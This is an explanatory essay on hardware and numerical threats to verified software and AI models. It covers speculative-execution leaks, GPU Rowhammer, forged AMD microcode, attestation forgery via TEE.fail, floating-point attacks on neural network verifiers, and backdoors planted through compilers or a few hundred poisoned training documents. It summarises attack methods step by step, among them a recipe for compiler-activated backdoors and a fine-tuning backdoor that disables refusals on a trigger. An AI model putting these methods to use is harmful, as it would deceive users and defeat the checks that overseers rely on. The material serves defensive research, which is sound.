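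In a Spectre attack, the processor speculatively reads data that the victim program may read, whereas Meltdown gave a program data that the hardware should have withheld. Meltdown was thus a flaw in particular chips. An operating system change called KAISER protected against it but, according to Kocher and colleagues, does not protect against Spectre. Spectre comes from speculation itself, which processors need to be fast, and *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) reports that manufacturers did not plan to prevent it completely in hardware.

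Meltdown broke a documented protection, but checking a chip against Reineke's correctness condition would not have exposed the flaw. The forbidden read never completed, so the registers and memory always held what the instruction set prescribed. A chip could therefore be fully proved to implement its instruction set and still have a flaw like Meltdown.

### Barriers in software

Programmers can stop the bounds-check attack with a barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait. Intel's guidelines suggest putting one called LFENCE after the comparison, as *You Shall Not Bypass* (2018) explains. The program then loses the time speculation would have saved, which can be hundreds of cycles if array1_size has to come from main memory. The paper proposes a faster method that makes the read depend on the result of the comparison. The processor can't start the read until the comparison finishes,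 but it can run unrelated instructions in the meantime.

Either method protects only the code it is applied to, and vulnerable code is hard to recognise. The 2021 analysis describes cases in which the processor mispredicts a test and then treats a value chosen by the attacker as an address, even though the test is unrelated to that value. Such code may contain no array or bounds check, so programmers would not expect it to need protection, and the existing defences in operating-system kernels would not cover it. A barrier after every test would be safer but would lose much of the speed gained from speculation.

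### Time protection in seL4

Operating systems already prevent programs from reading each other's memory. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, argued that they should also prevent one program from affecting another's timing, and built an experimental version of seL4 that does so. Programs that must be kept apart get separate copies of the kernel. Before switching from one copy to another, the kernel removes traces that the last program left in the processor, for instance by clearing caches.

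Proving that this works requires a new kind of model that includes time. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof is possible if the hardware satisfies a suitable contract with the operating system. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) builds on seL4's existing confidentiality proofs, which assume that each group of programs runs in fixed time slices, in a fixed order. None of the finished proofs listed for seL4 in May 2026 covers timing.

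Even with such a proof, time protection works only between programs that the kernel separates. It can't stop a script from reading the memory of the browser process it runs in, because the kernel treats the whole process as one program.

### Contracts for what a processor may leak

Time protection and any program that handles secrets both depend on guarantees about the hardware. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework for specifying these guarantees precisely. In Reineke's version, a contract is a set of rules, each with a condition on the next instruction and a function that selects what may leak. The processor whose division time varies needs only one rule, which is that if the next instruction is a division, the divisor leaks. A program's contract trace lists everything it may leak, so if a program loads 6 and 7 and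 divides 6 by 7, its trace contains only the number 7.

The contract splits the work between programmers and chip designers. The programmer shows that the trace is the same whatever the secrets are. The designer shows that, for any two runs on the chip,

same contract trace ⇒ same observations by the attacker

Together, these results imply that the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. If either fails, it is clear who must fix it. Suppose that under the contract, every multiplication leaks its second operand and every memory access leaks its address. Reineke shows that a program like the one with the bounds check is secure under this contract, because the contract models the program running in its proper order, where an invalid *x* never passes the test. A processor that speculates past the test and leaks the secret therefore violates the contract. Its designers must either change the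 chip or offer a weaker contract, which leaves more for programmers to do.

The contract replaces the vague assumption that the hardware has no side channels with a checkable statement. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) checks such contracts on circuit descriptions. But most commercial designs are secret, so outsiders mainly study open RISC-V designs, and nobody can yet buy an ordinary laptop or server processor with a proof that it meets such a contract.

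### New leaks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to find speculative leaks, often in the defences against earlier ones. *TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, gives the history of AMD's defences against planted predictions. After researchers showed that the first was insufficient, AMD adopted retpoline, which the Retbleed attack defeated. The Inception attack then defeated retpoline's replacement. AMD's next defence, saferet, plants a harmless prediction immediately before the kernel executes each return, the instruction that ends a function. Trujillo and Yan defeated saferet in August 2026.

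The two-instruction gap between the planting and the return normally lasts tens of nanoseconds, according to MIT EECS's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. Any program can set a timer that interrupts the processor. The attackers timed an interrupt to arrive in the gap and used it to plant a bad prediction again. On an AMD Zen 2 processor with the latest defences, they read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, they found the file that holds the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. AMD has released a patch, and its *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the problem to how Linux implements saferet. The researchers also caused mispredictions in the kernel on Intel processors, but Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) says the company knows of no complete attack on its chips and plans no new guidance.

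*New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 29 September 2026) describes an attack called Branch Target Reuse. It affects software that generates machine code while it runs, as browsers and the Linux kernel do. If the kernel deletes one piece of generated code and puts another in the same place, the processor may still use a prediction that belonged to the old code and jump speculatively to an unintended point in the new code. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* reports that the attack leaks kernel memory at about 8 bytes per second on Intel processors. The researchers saw the underlying behaviour on every Intel, AMD and Arm processor they tested, but built complete attacks only for Linux on Intel. Linux now has fixes. The researchers concluded that only hardware changes could eliminate this class of attack, according to *Новая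 разновидность проблемы Spectre v2 угрожает процессорам Intel, AMD и Arm* (2026) in the Russian magazine Хакер.

Other teams found leaks elsewhere:

- In August 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich presented Branch Privilege Injection. It exploits the delay before a predictor learns which privilege level a prediction belongs to (Semiconductor Engineering's *Compromising Spectre v2 HW Mitigations By Exploiting BPRC (ETH Zurich)*).
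- Another ETH Zurich attack of 2025, VMSCAPE, let a customer's virtual machine read secrets from the software that manages the cloud server, as Briefly's *VMSCAPE Spectre vulnerability leaks cloud secrets* reports.
- *TREVEX* (2026), published in May, describes an automated search of 20 processor designs. It found a new leak in how AMD processors divide fractional numbers, which even a malicious website can exploit.
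- In August 2026 researchers showed that three commercial RISC-V processors were vulnerable to all the major variants of Spectre, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026). They read kernel memory from one of them at 338 bytes per second.

Most of these demonstrations took place on machines the researchers controlled, but Cloudflare tested the attack on its production servers, where tens of thousands of customers' programs can share one process. To make timing attacks harder, the company stops the clock that these programs can see while they compute. Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, describe using a server elsewhere as a clock. Network delays are thousands of times longer than the few nanoseconds by which fast and slow memory reads differ, so they magnified the difference with a pattern of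 memory accesses that produced many fast reads in one case and many slow reads in the other.

The attackers stole a login token from a second program they had planted, at up to 12 bits per second with over 99% accuracy. That is up to 360 times faster than a 2021 attack, which managed 120 bits per hour. Cloudflare's monitoring missed the attack because it isolated suspicious programs only after they finished, and the attackers kept theirs running for hours. The company has since strengthened the monitoring and put hardware barriers between customers' memory. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years, but this is only moderately reassuring because the monitoring had missed this attack.

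These speeds are low, but a secret can be very short. The table shows how long each attack would take to read a 32-byte encryption key once the attacker knows where it is.

| Attack | Bytes per second | Time for 32 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre, within one program (2018) | 10,000 | 0.003 seconds |
| Spectre on RISC-V (2026) | 338 | 0.1 seconds |
| Branch Target Reuse (2026) | 8 | 4 seconds |
| TONTOU (2026) | 5.47 | 6 seconds |
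| Cloudflare's test | 1.5 | 21 seconds |

Finding the key is the harder part, because reading 16 gigabytes of memory at 8 bytes per second would take about 63 years. At that speed, a large AI model's weights are safe from direct copying, but an attacker could still steal the password or key that protects them.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Speculative-execution attacks leak data without changing it, so they can't make a proof kernel accept a false proof. Proof kernels also usually hold no secrets. Rowhammer is more dangerous to a proof kernel because it alters memory.

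Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells regularly. Each time a program accesses a row, the neighbouring rows lose a little more charge. If it accesses the same row often enough between refreshes, bits in the neighbouring rows can flip, even if they belong to another program. Newer memory chips look for rows that programs access unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers get around this by accessing many decoy rows as well.

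*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of Nvidia graphics cards, which many people use to run AI models. It flipped bits on an A6000 card to damage a model's weights and reduce its accuracy. A single flip can do great harm because it can drastically change a weight's value. In a common 16-bit format for fractional numbers, flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes 0.5 to 32,768. A proof about the model's original weights would still be valid, but it would not apply to the altered model running on the card.

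Three more attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, used bit flips to take control of the whole computer. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to cause far more flips:

| Attack | Nvidia card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

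Earlier attacks had in effect accessed the decoys as often as the important rows. Lin and colleagues found that the card merges repeated requests from one group of threads but usually not from different groups, so they spread the requests across groups. They also found that the memory's defence acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals, which let them concentrate on the important rows for longer.

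Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence. For every 16 bytes, the card stores extra bits that let it correct one flipped bit and detect two. If three or more bits flip, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips in the parts of memory they tested on four cards with error correction switched off. They then switched it on in the A6000 and caused about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error made the card unusable until someone reset it.

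Lin and colleagues could also still take control of the computer. After detecting a double flip, the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and in that time the attacker's program can use the corrupted data. The result is serious because error correction had stopped all the earlier attacks, but they tested only four cards of one generation, all with GDDR6 memory. They did not test the type of memory used by most of the chips that run the largest AI models.

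### Changing what the instructions do

Some of a processor's instructions are small programs written in microcode. Manufacturers distribute microcode updates to fix defects, and the processor checks a digital signature to verify that each update is genuine. This signature check is another small checker, and it was faulty on AMD's processors.

In February 2025 a team at Google published EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD signed processor updates. The manufacturer signs a short fingerprint of the update rather than the update itself, which is safe only if nobody can construct a different update with the same fingerprint. AMD computed its fingerprints with a function called CMAC, which prevents this only if the attacker doesn't know its secret key, according to a message on the security site Openwall (2025). AMD had used an example key printed in a public US government document, according to TechSpot,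 so the researchers could forge updates.

Rizzo, Janke and colleagues found the flaw and could use it to change how the processor's instructions behave. On a processor with forged microcode, the ARM or x86 model in a proof no longer describes the machine, and every program on it is affected, however carefully verified. A second proof checker on the same machine wouldn't help, because both checkers would use the altered instructions.

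AMD first listed its Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected and later added Zen 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*. Fixes exist, but Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) says that an operating-system update alone is not a complete fix. Owners also need new start-up firmware from their computer's manufacturer.

### Secure areas that rely on the chip

A trusted execution environment is a protected area where a program can run without the machine's owner reading or altering it. The processor encrypts the program's memory and produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running, which a remote customer can check before sending secrets. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell this as confidential computing. An AI company could use it to run its model on rented chips without revealing the weights, and a user could send private questions to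 the model.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the data passing between them. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the attack worked on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. Two attacks a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, had worked on the older DDR4.

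The recorded data was encrypted, but Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, as SC Media explains. If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same, so an observer can recognise repeated values and use them to work out what the program is doing. The researchers extracted secret keys this way, including the keys that sign attestations.

An operator who has stolen such a key can sign a false attestation. The researchers also used stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, running AI workloads without any protection while the attestation still looked valid, so a customer would have no way to notice. The same weakness would affect any agreement between AI developers or governments that relied on statements signed by chips. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix it.

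### Which systems are exposed

The importance of each attack depends on what access the attacker already has.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative leaks | To run code on the same processor, in some cases from a web page | Secrets in memory |
| Rowhammer on graphics cards | To run code on the same card | Data in memory, then control of the computer |
| EntrySign | Administrator rights on an unpatched AMD machine | Everything the processor computes |
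| TEE.fail | Physical access to the server | Keys and attestations |

Cloud services are the most exposed to the first two, because they run strangers' programs on shared hardware. A company that runs only its own software on its own machines faces much less risk, unless an attacker has already broken into one of its programs. seL4's users are often exposed too, since they choose a verified kernel to contain programs they don't trust.

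EntrySign is serious mainly for confidential computing, which is supposed to protect customers from the administrator. On an ordinary computer, an administrator can already read and change almost everything. Tenable's *CVE-2024-56161* says that forged microcode can expose or alter programs in AMD's protected environment. Physical access is hard for a thief to get, but the operator of a data centre has it every day, and confidential computing is also meant to guard against the operator.

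Even on a private laptop, someone who checks a stranger's proof may be exposed to one of these four attacks, because a Lean proof can contain metaprograms that run the stranger's code on the machine. In principle, such a program could use Rowhammer to alter the kernel's memory, since it needs only to read its own memory very quickly, which a sandbox normally allows. Exporting the proof as data, as comparator does, and then checking it on a second computer that has run none of the stranger's code removes that risk with little extra work.

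## Neural network verifiers and the arithmetic of deployed models

Ordinary rounding can make a running program differ from the one in a proof, even on a processor that nobody attacks. The clearest examples come from neural network verifiers, which are small checkers for AI models. A verifier tries to prove a property such as "no small change to this image alters its label". A successful proof lets users rely on that property without understanding how the network learned its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But most verifiers prove properties of networks computed in exact arithmetic, while deployed networks use rounded numbers.

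### How bound propagation works

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and usually replaces a negative total with zero. A classifier ends with one score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score.

A verifier can't try every permitted change to an image, because there are far too many. Bound propagation instead follows a range of values through the network. Suppose an image has only two pixels, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, and each may change by up to 0.1. Two neurons compute

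*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

and the network's output is *h*₁ − *h*₂, the lead of the label "cat" over the label "dog". The verifier works out three ranges:

1. *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.2 and 0.4, so *h*₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.1.
2. *a* − *b* is smallest at 0.5 − 0.4 and largest at 0.7 − 0.2, so *h*₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. The lead is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and at most 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0.

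The lead is always positive, so the label stays "cat" whatever the change. But the computed range is wider than necessary, because the method ignores that *h*₁ and *h*₂ depend on the same pixels. For these inputs the lead always equals 2*b*, which lies between 0.4 and 0.8. If the network subtracted another 0.3 from the lead, the true range would be 0.1 to 0.5, but the verifier would compute −0.1 to 0.7 and fail to prove a true property. More advanced verifiers carry formulas such as 2*b* from layer to layer, or split the problem into cases and solve each one, which takes longer.

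A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Bound propagation is sound but incomplete. As with proof kernels, soundness matters more than completeness.

### Three numbers that add up to 0 or 1

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format has room for 24 binary digits, so just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) it can represent only even whole numbers. Take *a* = 16,777,216, *b* = 1 and *c* = −16,777,216:

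(*a* + *b*) + *c* = 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 0

*a* + (*b* + *c*) = 16,777,216 − 16,777,215 = 1

In the first line the computer can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216, so the 1 disappears. In exact arithmetic both lines give 1.

A neuron may add thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software and the chip. A graphics card splits a long sum among many small processors, and the split can depend on how many images it handles at once. In exact arithmetic all these orders give the same result, so a proof about exact arithmetic doesn't distinguish between them.

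### The first practical attack

Researchers had noticed that verifiers occasionally gave wrong results, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to produce such errors systematically. Their target was MIPVerify, a verifier that is meant to be complete as well as sound. They trained small image classifiers and ran them with five different methods of computing the same layers in PyTorch, a popular AI framework. The attack has three steps:

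1. Take an image for which the verifier has proved the label stable, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different label.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels, and keep those that bring the network closer still, until rounding error changes the label.

Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each of two datasets with each of the five methods, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the network mislabelled even though the verifier had proved that no such image existed. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82.

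These images lie almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, where an ordinary photograph would seldom fall. An incomplete verifier is partly protected because the ranges it computes are wider than the true ones. CROWN, for example, proved the label stable for 29 of the 32 original images in one dataset, but for none of the darkened ones. This protection disappears if the attacker also supplies the network. When Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves, they got CROWN to accept a false claim too. They also warned against relying on a small safety margin, such as proving a property for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999, because an attacker who chooses the weights can make the rounding error larger than any fixed margin.

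### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, developed this second kind of attack and explained why careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't stop it. Write *f*(*x*) for the lead that the network gives input *x* in exact arithmetic. Write *r*(*x*, *E*) for the set of leads that the same network might produce in a deployment environment *E*, which includes the number format, the chip, the software and the order of operations. The set can have several members because the order may vary from run to run. They distinguish two properties of a verifier:

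- Theoretical soundness: if the verifier accepts, *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every permitted *x*.
- Practical soundness: if the verifier accepts, *z* ≥ 0 for every permitted *x* that the computer can represent and every *z* in *r*(*x*, *E*).

Many verifiers achieve the first by rounding the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so that the exact value always lies inside. Using exact arithmetic throughout also achieves it. Neither method ensures the second.

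Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds ω = 2⁵³, then subtracts ω. In the 64-bit format, ω + 1 rounds to ω, as 2²⁴ + 1 rounded to 2²⁴ above. A verifier that adds the terms in this order never has to round, so its range contains only 512. If the deployed program starts with ω instead, rounding removes each 1 as the program adds it, and the result is 0.

Bound propagation is practically sound if the deployed program always uses one known order of operations and the verifier follows it in the same number format. Szász and colleagues proved that there is no such guarantee when the order can vary. For any fixed rounding rule, there is an input and an order for which the verifier's range misses a result the network could produce. The proof requires only a sum, so the problem affects any network that contains one, as well as verifiers that carry formulas.

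### Networks that detect where they are running

To show that this matters in practice, Szász and colleagues built backdoored networks that are triggered by the computing environment instead of an input. They started from a network that reads handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy and added a detector neuron whose sum depends on how the computer carries it out. The network behaves normally unless the sum comes out to the value that triggers the backdoor, which changes the network's answers and lowers its accuracy to 0.11%.

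One pair of networks detects the number format by computing ω + 1 − ω, which gives 0 or 1 depending on the precision. Three more networks detect the order of addition. In Order1, adding from left to right gives 0, and many other orders give a different result. In Order2, adding from left to right gives 2, but the result is 0 if ω comes early in the sum. In Order3, the example with 512 ones, very few orders give 0.

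They ran the three order-detecting networks in eight environments, covering every combination of framework (PyTorch or Flux), hardware (an ordinary processor or a graphics card) and batch size (one image or ten). They also ran eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) in ten configurations on all the networks. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the first 100 test images.

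| Network | Where the backdoor became active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whenever the network ran in the targeted format | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | None of the 8 | 10 of 10 |

None of the verifiers was practically sound. Four configurations passed Order2, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, for example because their ranges happened to be wide enough. Ordinary testing could miss these backdoors too. With PyTorch on a graphics card, Order1 misclassified nearly every digit when given one image at a time but worked normally when given ten at a time.

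The rows differ in how strong their evidence is about real deployments. A user could avoid the precision attack by verifying the network in the same format in which it will run. Order3 never became active, so the verifiers failed only against an order that nobody observed. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complicated system might use. Order2 is the most worrying, because six configurations missed a backdoor that became active on a real graphics card. But an attacker has to build all these networks on purpose, and the results don't suggest that honestly trained networks behave this way.

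### Why practical soundness may cost more

To cover every order, a verifier needs the smallest and largest results that any order can produce. The number of ways to add a list grows from three for three numbers to more than 34 million for ten. Szász and colleagues proved that obvious shortcuts, such as adding the numbers from largest to smallest, don't always find the smallest result. They suspect the problem is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method solves every case quickly. Other researchers have proved that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard.

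The suspicion is plausible for the exact smallest and largest results, but a verifier doesn't need these. It can use a wider range that certainly contains every possible result and is quick to compute, though it will then prove fewer properties. Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect that one would have to make strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations.

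### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Before a network runs, developers often pass it through a deep-learning compiler, which turns its description into fast code for a particular chip. To save time, the compiler merges steps. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a simple example, in which

((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 becomes 0.1*x* + 0.2

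Both formulas are mathematically equivalent, but the computer rounds at different points in each. Compiling three image classifiers changed their outputs by between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. The label stayed the same for all 100 randomly chosen images, so a developer who ran this test would conclude that the compiler was harmless.

Chen and colleagues then designed models that magnify the tiny difference. The attacker publishes a model, and a customer downloads it, tests it, scans it for backdoors and compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler. The attacker prepares the model as follows:

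1. Split the network at an early layer and design a trigger, a small patch in the corner of an image, that makes the first part produce unusually large values.
2. Run the first part before and after compilation, and look for a threshold that triggered images exceed only in the compiled version.
3. Subtract this threshold from the neuron's total. Because the neuron replaces negative totals with zero, it now passes on a signal only for triggered images in the compiled model.
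4. Train the rest of the network to choose the attacker's label whenever the signal appears.

Suppose a triggered image gives a neuron the value 5.000001 before compilation and 5.000003 afterwards. With a threshold of 5.000002, the neuron outputs zero before compilation and a small positive number afterwards, and that difference can affect the later layers.

The researchers tested six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and OnnxRuntime) on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the models about as clean as ordinary ones. After compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label 96.64% to 100% of the time, depending on the combination. (The paper's abstract gives only the 100%.) On images without the trigger, the original and compiled models agreed at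 least 99.9% of the time. The attack also succeeded 99% of the time on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

Thompson's compiler put a backdoor into an honest program, whereas here the compiler is honest and the model exploits it.

Customers can't easily defend against this by testing the compiled model in another setting. Chen and colleagues made one model whose trigger worked 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card but only at chance level in the five other settings. Retraining three of the models weakened the backdoor without removing it. In the worst case, the trigger still worked 24% of the time, compared with 10% in a clean model.

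Translation validation, which removed gcc from seL4's trusted base on one board, doesn't yet solve the problem either. It requires the compiler's output to mean exactly the same as its input, which isn't true when a deep-learning compiler reorders rounded sums. Existing tools of this kind check for mistakes in the compiler's logic and aren't designed for rounding differences that don't come from such mistakes.

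### Natural triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers that nobody had planted. They took the 100 most downloaded suitable models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and compiled them with PyTorch's compiler. For each model, they searched for an image on which the two highest scores were almost equal, so that a tiny rounding difference could change the label. They then replaced unimportant pixels with random values as long as the label still changed in at least 80% of trials. The remaining pixels formed what they called a natural trigger, and 31 of the 100 models had one.

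This is good evidence that rounding determines some labels in widely used models. It is weaker evidence of a security risk, because the triggers are large and the search begins with an image for which the model's top two labels are already nearly tied. Chen and colleagues tested only one compiler and didn't show that an attacker could choose the resulting label.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

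The cheaper approach, accepting a wider range, is the basis of Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. It starts from a simple check. A number *L*, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the lead of one label over another can change as the image changes. If the permitted change is at most ε, the label is safe when

lead > *L* × ε

If the lead is 2 and *L* is 3, a change of 0.3 can reduce the lead by at most 0.9, so the label can't change. Murray and two colleagues had already built a formally verified program that performs this check in exact arithmetic.

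Murray first attacked that program. With ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter. In 16-bit arithmetic, he found them for changes of up to about 0.009, still well below the 0.141 to 0.3 at which he and his colleagues had evaluated the program. He then added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit-reading network and subtracted the combined effect at the end. In exact arithmetic the two almost cancel, so the network's accuracy barely changed, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In 32-bit arithmetic, the huge intermediate numbers caused large rounding errors. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that received a different label. A similar change to a network that classifies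 photographs made 370 of its certificates false. The verified program had made no arithmetic mistakes, but its guarantee depended on the false assumption that the network also used exact arithmetic.

His new check subtracts two further amounts:

lead − *L* × ε − (*E*₁ + *E*₂) > 0

*E*₁ bounds the rounding error for the original image, and *E*₂ bounds it for every permitted changed image. The check needs both because *L* describes only the exact network. The argument has to go from the computed lead to the exact lead at the original image, then to the exact lead at the changed image, and finally to the computed lead there. The bound on each sum's error holds for any order of addition, so the certifier doesn't have to search through the orders.

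The new certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found. The table shows how many test inputs it certified for ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measurements to tighten its limits.

| Data | Hidden layers | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
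|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8 of 128 neurons | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 12 of 128–256 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8 of 128–512 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS particle physics | 5 of 1,024 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 8 of 128–512 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 8 of 512 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

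Accounting for rounding only slightly reduces the number of images that can be verified, except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the permitted change. Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. DeepPoly, one of the verifiers in the earlier tests, also accounts for rounding, and Murray classes it as sound for floating-point execution, although it failed to catch Order3. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly's GPU version could still verify only 7.3% of the correctly labelled images it could verify in exact arithmetic, compared with 76.6% for Murray's certifier.

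The largest of these networks has about 4.2 million weights, going by its layer sizes, while large language models have hundreds of billions. The certifier also proves nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, because the worst-case error grows with the length of each sum and soon becomes too large. This is a serious limitation, since large models commonly run in 16-bit or smaller formats.

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, assuming ten standard facts about the size of matrices. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python with no proof. Its exact-arithmetic part gives the same results as the older verified program on three networks, and Murray audited the rest, which he had written with the help of AI tools. The theory assumes that the computer rounds the result of every operation in the standard way. TensorFlow, a common AI framework, violates this assumption in 32-bit arithmetic by replacing extremely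 small numbers with zero, so Murray ran his networks with a simple program on an ordinary processor. The theory doesn't cover the specialised code that makes networks fast on graphics cards.

Another option is to avoid rounding. Whole-number sums are the same in any order as long as they don't become too large for the format, so Jia and Rinard suggested restricting a network's weights and intermediate values to fixed steps. But at the time, researchers knew much less about training and verifying robust networks of this kind.

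### Which parts TorchLean checks

Like rounding, each conversion between formats can make the verified network differ from the one that runs. Developers usually write a network in PyTorch, export it to another format and give that version to a verifier. If the exported version treats the edges of an image differently, for example, the verifier may issue a valid certificate for the wrong network.

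*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network inside Lean. It turns supported programs into a graph of basic operations with a precise mathematical meaning, and uses that graph to run, train and verify the network. A user can interpret the same graph in exact arithmetic, in 32-bit arithmetic or with ranges of values, and can state in Lean which interpretation a theorem is about.

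Lean checks proofs about the graph, including one that TorchLean's training procedure computes the correct derivatives, provided that each operation in the graph meets certain conditions. Lean also checks certificates from outside verifiers such as CROWN against the graph. Users therefore have to trust Lean but not those verifiers, just as someone who trusts a proof kernel can ignore how a proof was found.

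The code for graphics cards remains unverified, including fast routines for matrix multiplication, convolution and attention, the operation that language models use to relate the words of a text to each other. George and colleagues describe these routines as "runtime interfaces, not as silently verified code". A theorem in TorchLean relates FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, to the ordinary definition, but it covers the method, not the program that runs on the card. That program determines the order in which the card adds numbers, so a network like Order2 could still behave differently on the card from the graph that Lean checked.

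## Training data and training code as unverified inputs

Neural network verifiers and TorchLean start from a network and a stated property, so they don't rule out behaviour that the network learned in training and nobody thought to check for. If a trained model is the component to be trusted, its training data is roughly like a program's source code, its training framework is like the compiler, and its weights are like the binary, which runs but is hard for people to read. Programmers write source code to specify what a program should do, but most of a language model's training data wasn't written for that purpose, and nobody has read all of it.

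Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to turn it into an assistant.

### How many poisoned documents plant a backdoor

Anyone can publish text on the web, so an attacker can try to plant a backdoor through documents that connect a trigger with a chosen response. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and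 the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment on models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated each combination three times, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded if a model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it.

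With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. For the largest model, 250 documents came to

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of the training tokens

compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. If the share had mattered, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest. Souly and colleagues tried only three numbers, so the true threshold could still differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5, but the results clearly rule out a fixed share.

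The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

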